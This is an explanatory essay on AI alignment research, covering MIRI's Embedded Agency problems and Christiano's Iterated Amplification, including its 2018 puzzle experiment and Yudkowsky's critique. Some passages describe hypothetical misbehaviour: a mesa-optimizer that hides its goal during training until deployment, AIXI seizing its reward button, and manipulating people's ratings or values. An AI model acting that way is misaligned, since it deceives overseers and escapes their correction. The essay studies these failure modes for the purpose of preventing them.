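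The standard formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and gets back an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees, and gives a program that is ℓ bits long a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards the programs that don't match its history so far. For each possible action, it averages the total future reward over the remaining programs, assuming that it will also choose well at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest average. No computer program can carry out this calculation, but every environment AIXI considers is a computer program, so AIXI never appears in any of the environments it considers. That is fine for Alexei, but not for Emmy, who runs on the same physics as everything around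 her.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI does well by being much bigger than its world. They don't mind that nobody can run it, and they compare themselves to a theorist who uses an abstract model to understand something while a programmer complains that the model would take too long to compute. A smaller machine that roughly imitated AIXI would still leave Emmy's other questions unanswered.

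### Decision theory: how an agent can talk itself into taking $5

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, A and U, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

```
A():
    spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
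        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The world pays out whichever amount the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof that the five is worth more, and takes the ten if it can't find one. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, though one would expect none to exist.

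The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for any sentence P, it can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P. A system that accepted "if P is provable, then P is true" for every sentence could therefore prove every sentence, including false ones. This is surprising because the principle seems like one a sensible system should accept.

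For the agent, let P be "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The second half seems plainly wrong, since the world pays 10 to an agent that takes 10. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent's search finds the proof.
2. In that proof x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The world then also returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
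4. Since the agent returned 5, "A() = 10" is false. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true whatever follows it, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent knows both programs and can prove this step itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable.
7. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Its logic is sound. The claim that the ten is worthless is true, but only because the agent never takes it. More thinking doesn't help, since it only gives the agent more time to find the proof.

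The program is slightly unfair because it treats the two bills differently. A fairer version could look for any proof about the value of each bill, starting with the shortest, and take the bill with the higher proven value. This agent takes the ten, because the straightforward proof is very short. But if the world is a more complicated program with exactly the same behavior, the straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent can go wrong again.

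The difficulty remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. To work out what would happen if it took the ten, a Bayesian agent divides the probability of "I take the ten and get $10" by the probability of "I take the ten". If it already knows it will take the five, both probabilities are zero and the result is undefined. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own hardware would avoid this, but it might then reason badly about the rare cases. Suppose it nearly always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects its reasoning to be faulty if it goes right, so it concludes that the right-hand path is terrible and keeps going left.

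Another repair is to force the agent to try each action at random now and then. It would learn what the ten is worth, provided it couldn't predict when a random trial was coming. This helps in many cases, but Demski and Garrabrant give an example where it fails. Someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer won't hire an applicant who plans to steal, but a single random theft may go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it. From random trials, the agent learns only what happens when it steals unpredictably, so it doesn't learn that planning to steal would keep it from getting the job.

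Similar trouble arises when the world contains a copy of the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical programs must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Say they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other program does. But identical programs will make the same choice, so both would be better off cooperating. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether each copy should act as though it controlled both, and how much control it should assume over a program that is only similar.

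Embedded Agency is more hopeful about a card game in which keeping a secret saves money. Alice draws a high or low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high and she loses a whole dollar, so her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. An agent that uses updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, keeps the card hidden, because it follows the plan that would have seemed best before it saw the card. But it has to foresee every situation that might arise, and an agent much smaller than its world can't do that.

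### Embedded world-models: when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Proofs that this works usually assume that the true hypothesis is in the set. Emmy can't assume this, because a complete model of the world would include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is and would have to fit inside her head along with everything else.

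A learner can go wrong when the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and starts with even odds between them. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them, so when heads are ten ahead, the learner gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the coin is biased towards heads. But the lead in a long run of fair tosses keeps wandering, and sooner or later tails will be ten ahead. The learner keeps swinging forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Demski and Garrabrant list this among the dangers, along with probabilities that don't match how often things happen and wrong conclusions about what causes what.

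Emmy can still be sure of predicting nearly as well as the best method she has considered. If she gives a method of prediction a starting weight of 1/1,024, her total score, measured by the logarithm of the probabilities she assigned, will never fall more than 10 bits behind that method's, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. But she most needs a similar guarantee about her actions, and she doesn't have one. The existing results that AIXI acts well all assume that the truth is among its hypotheses.

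Self-reference makes matters worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build something else, so no map can be right. Players in rock-paper-scissors are in much the same position if each can predict the other. If each does so by running the other's program, which in turn runs theirs, neither calculation ever ends.

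Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a partial solution in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, such as whether another program will ever halt. An oracle usually can't answer questions about machines that use that same oracle, but their *reflective oracle* can, because it answers at random wherever a definite answer would contradict itself. Agents with such an oracle can treat one another as ordinary parts of the world, and each can give some probability to what the others will really do, which game theorists call having a "grain of truth". But these agents still have unlimited computing power, so they know every consequence of their own beliefs.

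Emmy might know the exact laws of physics and still be unable to work out what will happen tomorrow. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. No program can assign probabilities that are consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. If a learner simply updates on each new proof, its probabilities can swing back and forth, like those of the learner in the coin example.

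Bayesians usually require that nobody could offer an agent a set of bets that it is sure to lose. MIRI's *logical induction*, from 2016, lowers this standard and only requires the agent to resist betting schemes that someone could compute quickly. Demski and Garrabrant present it as an early attempt.

### Robust delegation: trusting something smarter than you

An agent that can't think well enough to reach its goals may build a more capable successor. The builder has all the power at first, since it decides what to build, but it needs to know that the much smarter successor won't use its intelligence against the builder's goals. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor's own problem to helping a toddler get what it wants. The toddler's picture of the world may make no sense, and a clever helper could get the toddler to seem to want almost anything.

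An embedded agent also faces this problem as it learns. Its future self is another part of the world, so keeping its goals stable is almost the same as building a helper that shares them. It has to trust that later self without being able to predict what it will do, much as someone planning a drive to another city chooses the route but not every turn of the wheel.

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor. Suppose the agent trusts its successor because the successor acts only on what it can prove, using the same rules as the agent. To justify that trust, the agent has to believe that whatever those rules prove is true, and a system that can prove this about itself can prove anything. An agent could instead trust its future self without giving a reason, but then it may put off a task forever, always confident that it will do the task later. By 2018, researchers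 had avoided both failures only for limited kinds of agent, such as ones that stop once a result is good enough.

A builder who trusts the successor's reasoning still has to give the successor a target, which is likely to be a proxy for what the builder wants. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize for it. Demski and Garrabrant divide the law into four forms, following a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Garrabrant.

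*Regressional* Goodhart happens because the measure is noisy. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get players who are worse than their height suggested. Demski and Garrabrant also give a starker case, in which the true value *y* is usually close to zero (it has a normal distribution with variance 1) and the measure *x* is either *y* + 10 or *y* − 10, with equal chances. Suppose one option scores 10.7 and another scores −8.4. The first looks far better, but true values near 20 or −18 are practically impossible, so the first must be worth 0.7 and the second 1.6. Someone who knows how the noise works can correct for it and choose the second. Regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to deal with, though the correction is often too hard to calculate and depends on having the right model of the noise.

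*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimising hard for a measure leads to cases unlike any it was tested on. Among ordinary people, taller players may well be better at basketball. But a coach who searched the world for the tallest people might find some whose height comes from an illness that makes it hard for them to run. The failure can happen suddenly, after weaker optimisation has gone well.

One partial defence is a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few options instead of the very best. The designer starts with a trusted set of actions whose average error is at most *c*. If the quantilizer picks from the top fraction *f* of them, it overestimates its choice by at most *c/f* on average. If *c* is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for the top tenth and 1 for the top hundredth. A designer who wants better results therefore has to accept more risk. Demski and Garrabrant add that nobody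 has explained where the trusted set would come from, and that a quantilizer has no reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

In *causal* Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent deliberately manipulates the measure. This can happen even with helpers that someone builds from scratch, because a search through enough possible designs may find one that behaves like an adversary. The four forms tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger, so designers may learn little about a strong system from a fix that works on a weak one.

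AIXI has a related fault. If its programmers press a button to reward it, it will try to seize the button. In 2011, the computer scientist Daniel Dewey proposed a better design, in which the agent uses its current utility function to score each plan's predicted outcome. The agent then has no reason to hack that function, because the current function would give that plan a poor score. The designers still have to choose the function. If the agent is supposed to learn it from people, it might find it easier to give them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

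### Subsystem alignment: a part with its own aim

A large task has to be broken into smaller ones. An agent that builds houses might set up a part of itself to build stairs, and if that part cares only about stairs, it may damage the house to improve them. Giving that part the whole goal of building houses would defeat the purpose of splitting up the task.

Demski and Garrabrant think designers might manage this for parts they create deliberately. They worry more about parts that nobody meant to create. Machine-learning researchers usually search through a huge range of programs and keep whatever does well, rather than writing the program they want themselves. If the problem is rich enough, the winning program may itself search for ways to achieve something. In the current text, they call the original search the *base optimizer* and the program it finds a *mesa-optimizer*. The mesa-optimizer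 must have helped with the base optimizer's goal during the search to be selected, but its own goal may be different. For example, a search for something that makes pizza might find something that enjoys kneading dough.

The difference between the mesa-optimizer's objective and the base optimizer's can stay hidden until conditions change. A capable mesa-optimizer might detect that it is in training, do what the base optimizer rewards, and wait for signs that training has ended. Evolution is the closest real example. It selected animals for having surviving offspring, but the people it produced want many other things and have learned to interfere with the process.

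Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to show that testing is a poor defence. A designer needs a program that will only ever output 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The designer can't understand the code and can only watch it run. Among the programs of a given length L that eventually output a 0, one takes the longest to do so. To be certain that a program of that length is safe, the designer would have to watch it for that long. But this delay grows with L faster than any function a computer can calculate (mathematicians call such functions Busy Beaver functions). Even if every other program of length L output a 0 at once, the average delay, which is the longest delay divided by the number of programs, would still grow faster than any computable function.

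The case leaves out everything that might make real software easier to check, including being able to read its code. But it shows that good behaviour in tests isn't conclusive on its own, however long the tests run. Demski and Garrabrant would prefer to rely less on huge searches and more on "figuring things out", though they admit they don't know how to solve an unfamiliar problem without trying things.

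### Old problems around a new question

MIRI had already identified most of these problems. A reader of *Embedded Agents*, the sequence's opening chapter, asked in the comments how much of the alignment problem embedded agency represented. Garrabrant replied that the sequence was basically a rearrangement of MIRI's agent foundations programme. MIRI had previously presented a collection of things it wished it understood about aligning AI, and the sequence presented nearly the same collection as pieces of one mystery about how the universe works. He thought the overlap was natural, since people had found the problems by noticing what was still mysterious about agents.

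The rearrangement also showed connections between the problems. In the older presentation, someone could work on Löb's theorem without seeing what it had to do with specifying human values. Embedded Agency uses the theorem to explain both a bad choice between two bills and an agent's inability to trust its successor. Three of the four problems also involve the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, and the damage when that assumption fails.

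But it isn't clear from a single mystery how the answers would make an AI system safer. Present-day systems don't search for proofs about their own source code, and the reader's question about the size of the problem was fair. Garrabrant gave no percentage. He didn't want people to read a defence of his research as an official statement from the leader of MIRI's agent foundations team. On the other parts of the alignment problem, he wrote, "That is what I am trying to figure out." He said the work was more likely to help if there was plenty of time before advanced AI arrived. He compared it to science and considered most other alignment work closer to engineering.

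MIRI's closing post, *Embedded Curiosities*, published on 8 November 2018, took up the same objection. It argued that researchers had the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is, since those concepts stop working once the agent is inside the world. Developers who still had only those concepts when they built very powerful systems would be in a bad position to understand what they had built. In most cases MIRI was not trying to link a research problem to a particular failure. It was not predicting that a real AI system would fail because it was "too Bayesian", and it didn't expect anyone to write one in second-order logic. MIRI also didn't expect the answers to emerge from ordinary work on making AI more capable, because developers could produce capable systems by brute force without understanding them, as evolution did with human brains.

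Embedded Agency also defends curiosity as a way of working, though not as the ultimate reason for doing the research. It argues that people who judge every question by its practical impact are tempted to rely on shaky assumptions to reach solid conclusions quickly, and that curiosity leads them to return to what confuses them.

This corrects a misreading of the sequence by explaining why the five-and-ten agent isn't meant to model a future product. It answers the objection less well, because it doesn't show that developers need a theory of embedded agency before they can build safe systems. The authors said they hadn't tried to argue that here.

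### Research on embeddedness since 2018

The August 2020 revision kept the four problems and answered the objection in much the same way. Garrabrant's own work then moved towards new mathematics for these problems. A Cartesian frame, which he introduced in October 2020, is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. One can divide the same world into agent and environment in different ways and compare the tables, which is relevant to decision theory. His finite factored sets, from 2021, represent possible worlds as combinations of independent factors, from which one can work out which events come before others. They are relevant to decision theory and world-models.

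Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, deals with learners whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The learner chooses the action with the best worst case.

In 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left the organisation. By then, work on embedded agency no longer depended on MIRI, and in 2025 three groups of academic and industry researchers published formal papers on it. All three papers concern world-models, and one also addresses decision theory.

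*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) examines the difference in size between an agent and its world. It represents an agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. The grid is infinite and the agent occupies a finite part of it, so the agent is always smaller than its world, however much capacity it gains.

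They then define a goal, *interactivity*, that requires an agent to keep behaving in new and complex ways that it can still learn to predict from its past. An agent that stops learning does worse. In their tests on an artificial problem, ordinary deep neural networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew. But their main result about how the agent and environment interact assumes a clean boundary between the two, with definite inputs and outputs, which is one of the things Demski and Garrabrant say Emmy lacks.

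AIXI's failure as an embedded agent turned out to be harder to prove than people had assumed. Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, looked for a solid formal proof and didn't find one. So Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most obvious repair, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI looks for programs that explain its observations given its actions, while joint AIXI looks for programs that explain its observations and actions together, as if its choices came from the same laws as everything else.

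Wyeth and Hutter tested the idea on a very simple world, which repeats the agent's last action back to it. If the actions are 0, 1, 1, the observations are 0, 1, 1. But there is a sequence of actions, too irregular for any program to produce, on which joint AIXI never permanently learns this pattern. The probability it gives to the whole correct series of observations falls towards zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive number. With a small change, rescaling its predictions so that they always add up to 1, joint AIXI learns this world and any other without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that an adversary picked the sequence. Joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice.

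They think the better repair is reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers built in 2015 with reflective oracles. It can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, and a computer could in principle approximate it ever more closely. Demski and Garrabrant state without qualification that embedded agents are non-Bayesian, but one reader objected that reflective AIXI is Bayesian and was designed to be embedded. The statement holds if an embedded agent must have limited computing power, as Emmy does. But the sequence's list of what makes an agent embedded includes being smaller than its environment, not having limited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would handle repeated self-improvement, because it has no such limit, which leaves robust delegation unsolved.

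The most ambitious of the three papers, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), comes from a team led by Google researchers. It describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent assigns probabilities to whole universes that contain both it and the other agents, giving more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because a single piece of program can serve for both. Each agent therefore starts out expecting that others may think as it does. Using an extended form of reflective oracle, the researchers prove that the true universe is always among the agent's hypotheses, which solves the grain-of-truth problem for agents with unlimited computing power.

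It also gives them an answer to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Their agent follows evidential decision theory, so it treats its own choice as evidence about what its twin will do. With the payments given earlier, it expects $3 if it cooperates and $1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Under the main rival, causal decision theory, an agent treats its choice as an intervention from outside the world, and would defect. Meulemans and colleagues think that view suits an agent like Alexei, who is outside his world. Their own agent doesn't know exactly which program it is, so it evaluates an action by considering the universes in which it is the kind of agent that takes that action. It therefore never has to imagine its own program doing something logically impossible.

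A version of the five-and-ten problem still arises. Such an agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a universe with very low rewards. It then never departs from that behaviour, so it never finds out that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed behaviour, in any environment without randomness, there are beliefs under which the agent will judge that behaviour best. They suggest making the agent explore more actively, but warn that random exploration can be unsafe and may leave an agent unable to act at all.

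## What does Iterated Amplification propose?

Christiano proposes training an AI system on tasks that no person could perform or judge alone, by having copies of the system help its human supervisor. The supervisor becomes more capable as the system does. In 2018 he presented this as a research programme with several missing parts, and much of the later debate has been about whether anyone can supply them.

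### Aligning the kind of AI that people already know how to build

Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of agents before anyone built very powerful ones, while Christiano prepared for the possibility that powerful agents would come first. He focused on *prosaic* AI, meaning advanced AI that developers could build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, mostly by scaling up neural networks and reinforcement learning. Nobody knew in 2018 how far scaling would go, but if it produced very powerful AI, a solution to alignment would have to work with those methods.

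Christiano also wants an aligned system to be competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as the unaligned system that a less careful developer could train. Otherwise people would have a strong incentive to use the unsafe one. *Prize for probable problems*, his March 2018 contest for criticisms of the scheme, described the aim as an aligned counterpart for each powerful technique. In a reply printed in Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Christiano said that even a scheme that made AI ten times slower would almost certainly fail.

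The main obstacle is the training signal. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can check whether a picture shows a cat. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system. A planner could judge a design by how well the system worked ten years later, but that feedback would come too slowly for a learner to learn much. The planner could use passengers' reported satisfaction instead, but a capable learner might manipulate passengers into giving high ratings.

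### The training loop

The procedure starts with a person, H, and a weak model, A₀. Each round has two steps:

1. *Amplify.* H receives a question, breaks it into smaller ones, sends each to a copy of the current model, and uses the replies to write an answer.
2. *Distil.* A new model learns to give that answer directly, without H's help and without splitting up the question.

The new model then becomes H's assistant for the next round. Stuart Armstrong wrote this rule as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])) in his critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. Amplification makes the system more capable but slow, since a person and several models must work on every question. Distillation makes it fast again but usually loses some of the improvement. The system improves overall as long as amplification adds more capability in each round than distillation loses.

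Suppose H has to choose between two designs for a transit system. H might ask one copy of the model which design would be more useful, another which would cost more and cause more disruption, and a third what could go wrong with each. The second copy would need some understanding of construction, maintenance and the effects on people living nearby. H then has to weigh a shorter commute against two years of roadworks, and there is no outside score for that decision. The model learns H's values from how H combines the answers, as it learns about transit.

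The gain in each round can be small. Christiano and colleagues point out that a copy can still learn from a team only 10% better than itself. The copies can also work one after another, and they avoid the office politics of a human team because training gives each copy no aim except answering its question.

The simplest form of distillation is training a model to copy the team's answers. Evan Hubinger called this imitative amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) and added a safeguard: the team also inspects the model from time to time during training. Alternatively, the team could grade the model's answers and use reinforcement learning to train it to earn high grades. Christiano's description of the scheme allows either approach. It treats reward learning, amplification and robustness as separate components, each of which could use different methods.

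AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. It used a slow search through possible moves to improve on its network's first guesses, trained the network to predict the result of the search, and repeated this many times. But AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to determine who had won. Iterated amplification has no such external check, so its success depends on whether H and the copies preserve the right aim from one round to the next.

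In his preface, Christiano listed three hopes on which this depends:

- If an overseer is smarter than the system in training, developers can safely use the overseer's judgement as the objective.
- The system can learn from infrequent feedback, so the overseer can be slow and expensive.
- A team of aligned agents can be smarter than any of its members and still be aligned.

If all of these hold, the argument works like a proof by induction. The person is aligned to begin with. If the current model is also aligned, then the person and several copies of the model make an aligned team that is smarter than the model alone, and that team can safely train a slightly smarter successor. By repeating this step, developers could build very capable systems without ever training a system smarter than its supervisor.

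An induction fails if any step fails, and real training is never exact. Christiano hoped that errors would shrink because the models would be corrigible, meaning they would keep people informed and in control, and even a slightly faulty one would help its overseers find and correct its mistakes. He also preferred systems that take whatever action their overseer would approve of most, since a person would presumably not approve of losing control. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that a system could learn corrigibility from small pieces of work. His argument won $5,000, the largest prize listed in *Prize for probable problems*.

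### HCH, or a very large number of people with one day each

If distillation were perfect and the rounds went on forever, the final system would answer any question exactly as H would with access to that same system. Christiano called this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

A finite version is easier to picture. H receives a question and passes five sub-questions to five copies of H. Each copy passes on five more, and so on for four levels:

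| Level | People answering |
|---|---|
| Top | 1 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 4 | 625 |

The 625 people at the bottom answer directly, and everyone above them combines five replies. If each of the 781 people works for only a day, the answer at the top draws on more than two years of work.

Training never requires anyone to assemble this tree. If A₀ perfectly imitates H working alone, then A₁ learns from H working with five copies of A₀, and so imitates a tree with one level below the top. A₄ imitates the whole tree of 781, though each of its training examples needs only one person and five calls to A₃. A tree with ten levels below the top would have almost ten million people at the bottom, and each training example would still need only one person and five calls to A₉.

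The tree defines the right answers, but the trained model doesn't have to reason in the form of a tree. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own way to those answers, because splitting a problem into independent pieces is often much less efficient than thinking about it as a whole.

This also makes HCH useful as a standard for judging other methods. If HCH would give excellent and trustworthy answers, a training method that comes close to HCH is probably good. But it's hard to know whether a huge number of people who each see a small part of a problem would together solve it well. Demski wrote in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that he was uncertain about HCH as a gold standard.

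### Three things to amplify

In Christiano's sequence, each round has to improve or protect a model's reliability and security as well as its ability. Reliability is how rarely the model goes wrong by chance, and security is how well it withstands someone trying to make it go wrong.

Capability amplification means using a weak agent to build a stronger one. Christiano looks for obstructions, which are levels of ability that no arrangement of weaker agents could exceed. If a person can't learn calculus in a day, for example, it isn't obvious that any number of people with one day each could use it. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) concluded that capability amplification seemed "less tractable" than his other problems and was probably a poor choice for machine-learning researchers interested in alignment. A reader was very surprised to find this conclusion in a sequence about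 amplification and asked for an explanation.

Reliability matters because errors accumulate in a tree. If each of five sub-answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, all five are right only 59% of the time. H can improve on this by asking three copies each sub-question and taking the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies fail or when all three do:

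3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, so all five sub-answers are right about 87% of the time. Taking a majority of three such majorities lowers the error rate to about 0.23% but requires nine calls per question.

The assumption that the copies err independently is weak, because they have the same parameters and learned from the same data, so a question that misleads one will often mislead the others. If all three copies always fail on the same questions, voting leaves the error rate at 10%. If half the errors come from questions that fool every copy and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring the rate below 5%. Separately trained models would help a little, but they would probably have learned from similar data. Voting also requires answers that H can compare, which is easy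 for numbers but difficult for transit plans.

An attacker can look for those shared failures. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. Security amplification is an attempt to combine agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The hope is that the group can break a long, complicated query into simpler pieces, and that simpler pieces leave less room for an attack.

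Limiting a group's members to very short messages could plausibly make the group safe, because there are fewer possible messages to test. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word messages, far too many to test, but only a million two-word messages. However, two words can't convey much, so the group may not be able to do anything difficult. Someone who thought security amplification was probably harder than it looked won $3,000 in Christiano's contest.

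### What the 2018 experiment tested

OpenAI announced the first experiment on 22 October 2018, a week before the forum opened, and said the work was in its very early stages. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether training in this loop would work at all. When a model learns from a team that includes copies of itself, its training target keeps changing, and nothing outside the loop corrects the model if it drifts.

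"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tests the method on five puzzles from computer science. The researchers could check the correct answer to each puzzle, but the model was not given it during amplification. A short program took the place of the human expert, splitting each puzzle into easier questions and combining the replies.

| Puzzle | What the model had to answer | Calls to the expert program |
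|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after repeated use of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label on the group of connected points that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The number of steps from one point to another | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all entries that match a pattern | 10,000 |

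The shuffle is the easiest to follow. To find where a card ends up after 40 shuffles, the program first finds where it ends up after 20, then finds where a card starting from that place ends up after another 20. It reduces 20 shuffles to 10 and 10 to 5 in the same way. The program can look up the effect of a single shuffle directly.

At first the model answered at random, so the program's questions to it were useless. But the program could work out two or three shuffles by direct look-ups alone, and the model soon learned to copy those answers. The program could then use the model to handle four to seven shuffles, and so on up to 63. The program and model together were always slightly ahead of the model alone, which learned by imitating their answers.

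Finding a shortest path was harder to break down, because there is no obvious way to halve the problem. The program queries the model for a first step towards the destination, takes a second candidate either from the model or at random from the neighbouring points, and then uses the model to judge which of the two is closer to the destination. This only becomes useful as the model's estimates improve.

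To call the expert less often, the researchers trained a second model to imitate it, and this second model produced most of the training data. The main model still had to practise on a very large number of questions, but the expert had to demonstrate only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions for each puzzle. Ordinary supervised learning, where the model is trained on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples.

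Amplification learned all five puzzles, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with supervised learning, though it used about twice as much computation per question. This met the goal of matching supervised learning with less information, which matters because the method is for problems where nobody has the correct answers.

The experiment left people out, and Christiano and his colleagues acknowledged that it couldn't show whether people can break up interesting real-world problems or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that would result. They had also chosen puzzles with a known good decomposition, and a set of practice questions that covered every sub-question the program would ask. A developer who wanted help with economic policy would have to work out both the decomposition and the practice questions.

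### Can people solve hard problems in small pieces?

Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller's research nonprofit, studied what the experiment had left out. His post in the sequence introduced *factored cognition*, the idea that people could do sophisticated thinking by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks. Researchers can test this without advanced AI by having people do the models' tasks and seeing how well the group does.

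In one of Ought's experiments, programmers took turns working on mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes on a problem and could leave notes for the next person. This was harder than ordinary teamwork, because each newcomer had to spend part of the ten minutes working out what the earlier notes meant. It was also a strict test of the idea behind HCH, in which everyone starts without any memory of the larger problem.

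OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, tried a more practical version in 2021. They trained a model based on GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People could judge each step without reading the book. The final summaries were sensible, and about 5% were as good as summaries written by people. But many read like lists of events, as one might expect when no step involves looking at the whole book.

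The 2021 results support the view that people can supervise some long tasks piece by piece. But summarising a book is unusually easy to divide, since the text is already split into pages, and the results don't show whether the same approach would work for scientific discovery or economic policy. Ought moved towards building Elicit, an AI research assistant that breaks literature searches and reviews into steps. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

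### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's answers

Yudkowsky's critique is helpful because Christiano answered it point by point in the same text. Yudkowsky wrote it in March 2018 and posted it in May, warning that he might be criticising his own misunderstanding. He said Christiano's replies dealt with some of his questions individually but seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that he couldn't see any single version of the scheme that worked as a whole.

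He objects mainly to the hope that a team of aligned agents will itself be aligned. Suppose that thousands of decent people carry out the steps of a computer program by hand. Their decency has no effect on the result, because none of them knows what the program does. Yudkowsky called such an organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language.

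As a test, Yudkowsky asked how agents who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can get no further than algebra by its end, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they do it by blindly running a larger process that understands the mathematics, that process is what needs to be aligned.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. But he argued that misalignment is caused by specific processes, ones that search hard for ways to achieve the wrong thing. He wanted to start with agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. He thought he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about how far people can break thinking into parts, and he proposed settling that by experiment. I think he was right about where they differed, but with the AI of 2018, nobody could run the experiment on anything as hard as Yudkowsky's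 example.

Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo. He imagined a network whose Go play improves somewhat the longer it runs, but eventually levels off. Training a second network to reach the same state faster, then running it for longer, wouldn't keep improving the play, because nothing in the process measures who wins. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a serious limit. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if they worked in short stretches.

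Yudkowsky liked the imitation part of the scheme best. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy as the person. With ordinary training, a developer can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but checking that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals, is much harder. A perfect imitation would avoid this problem.

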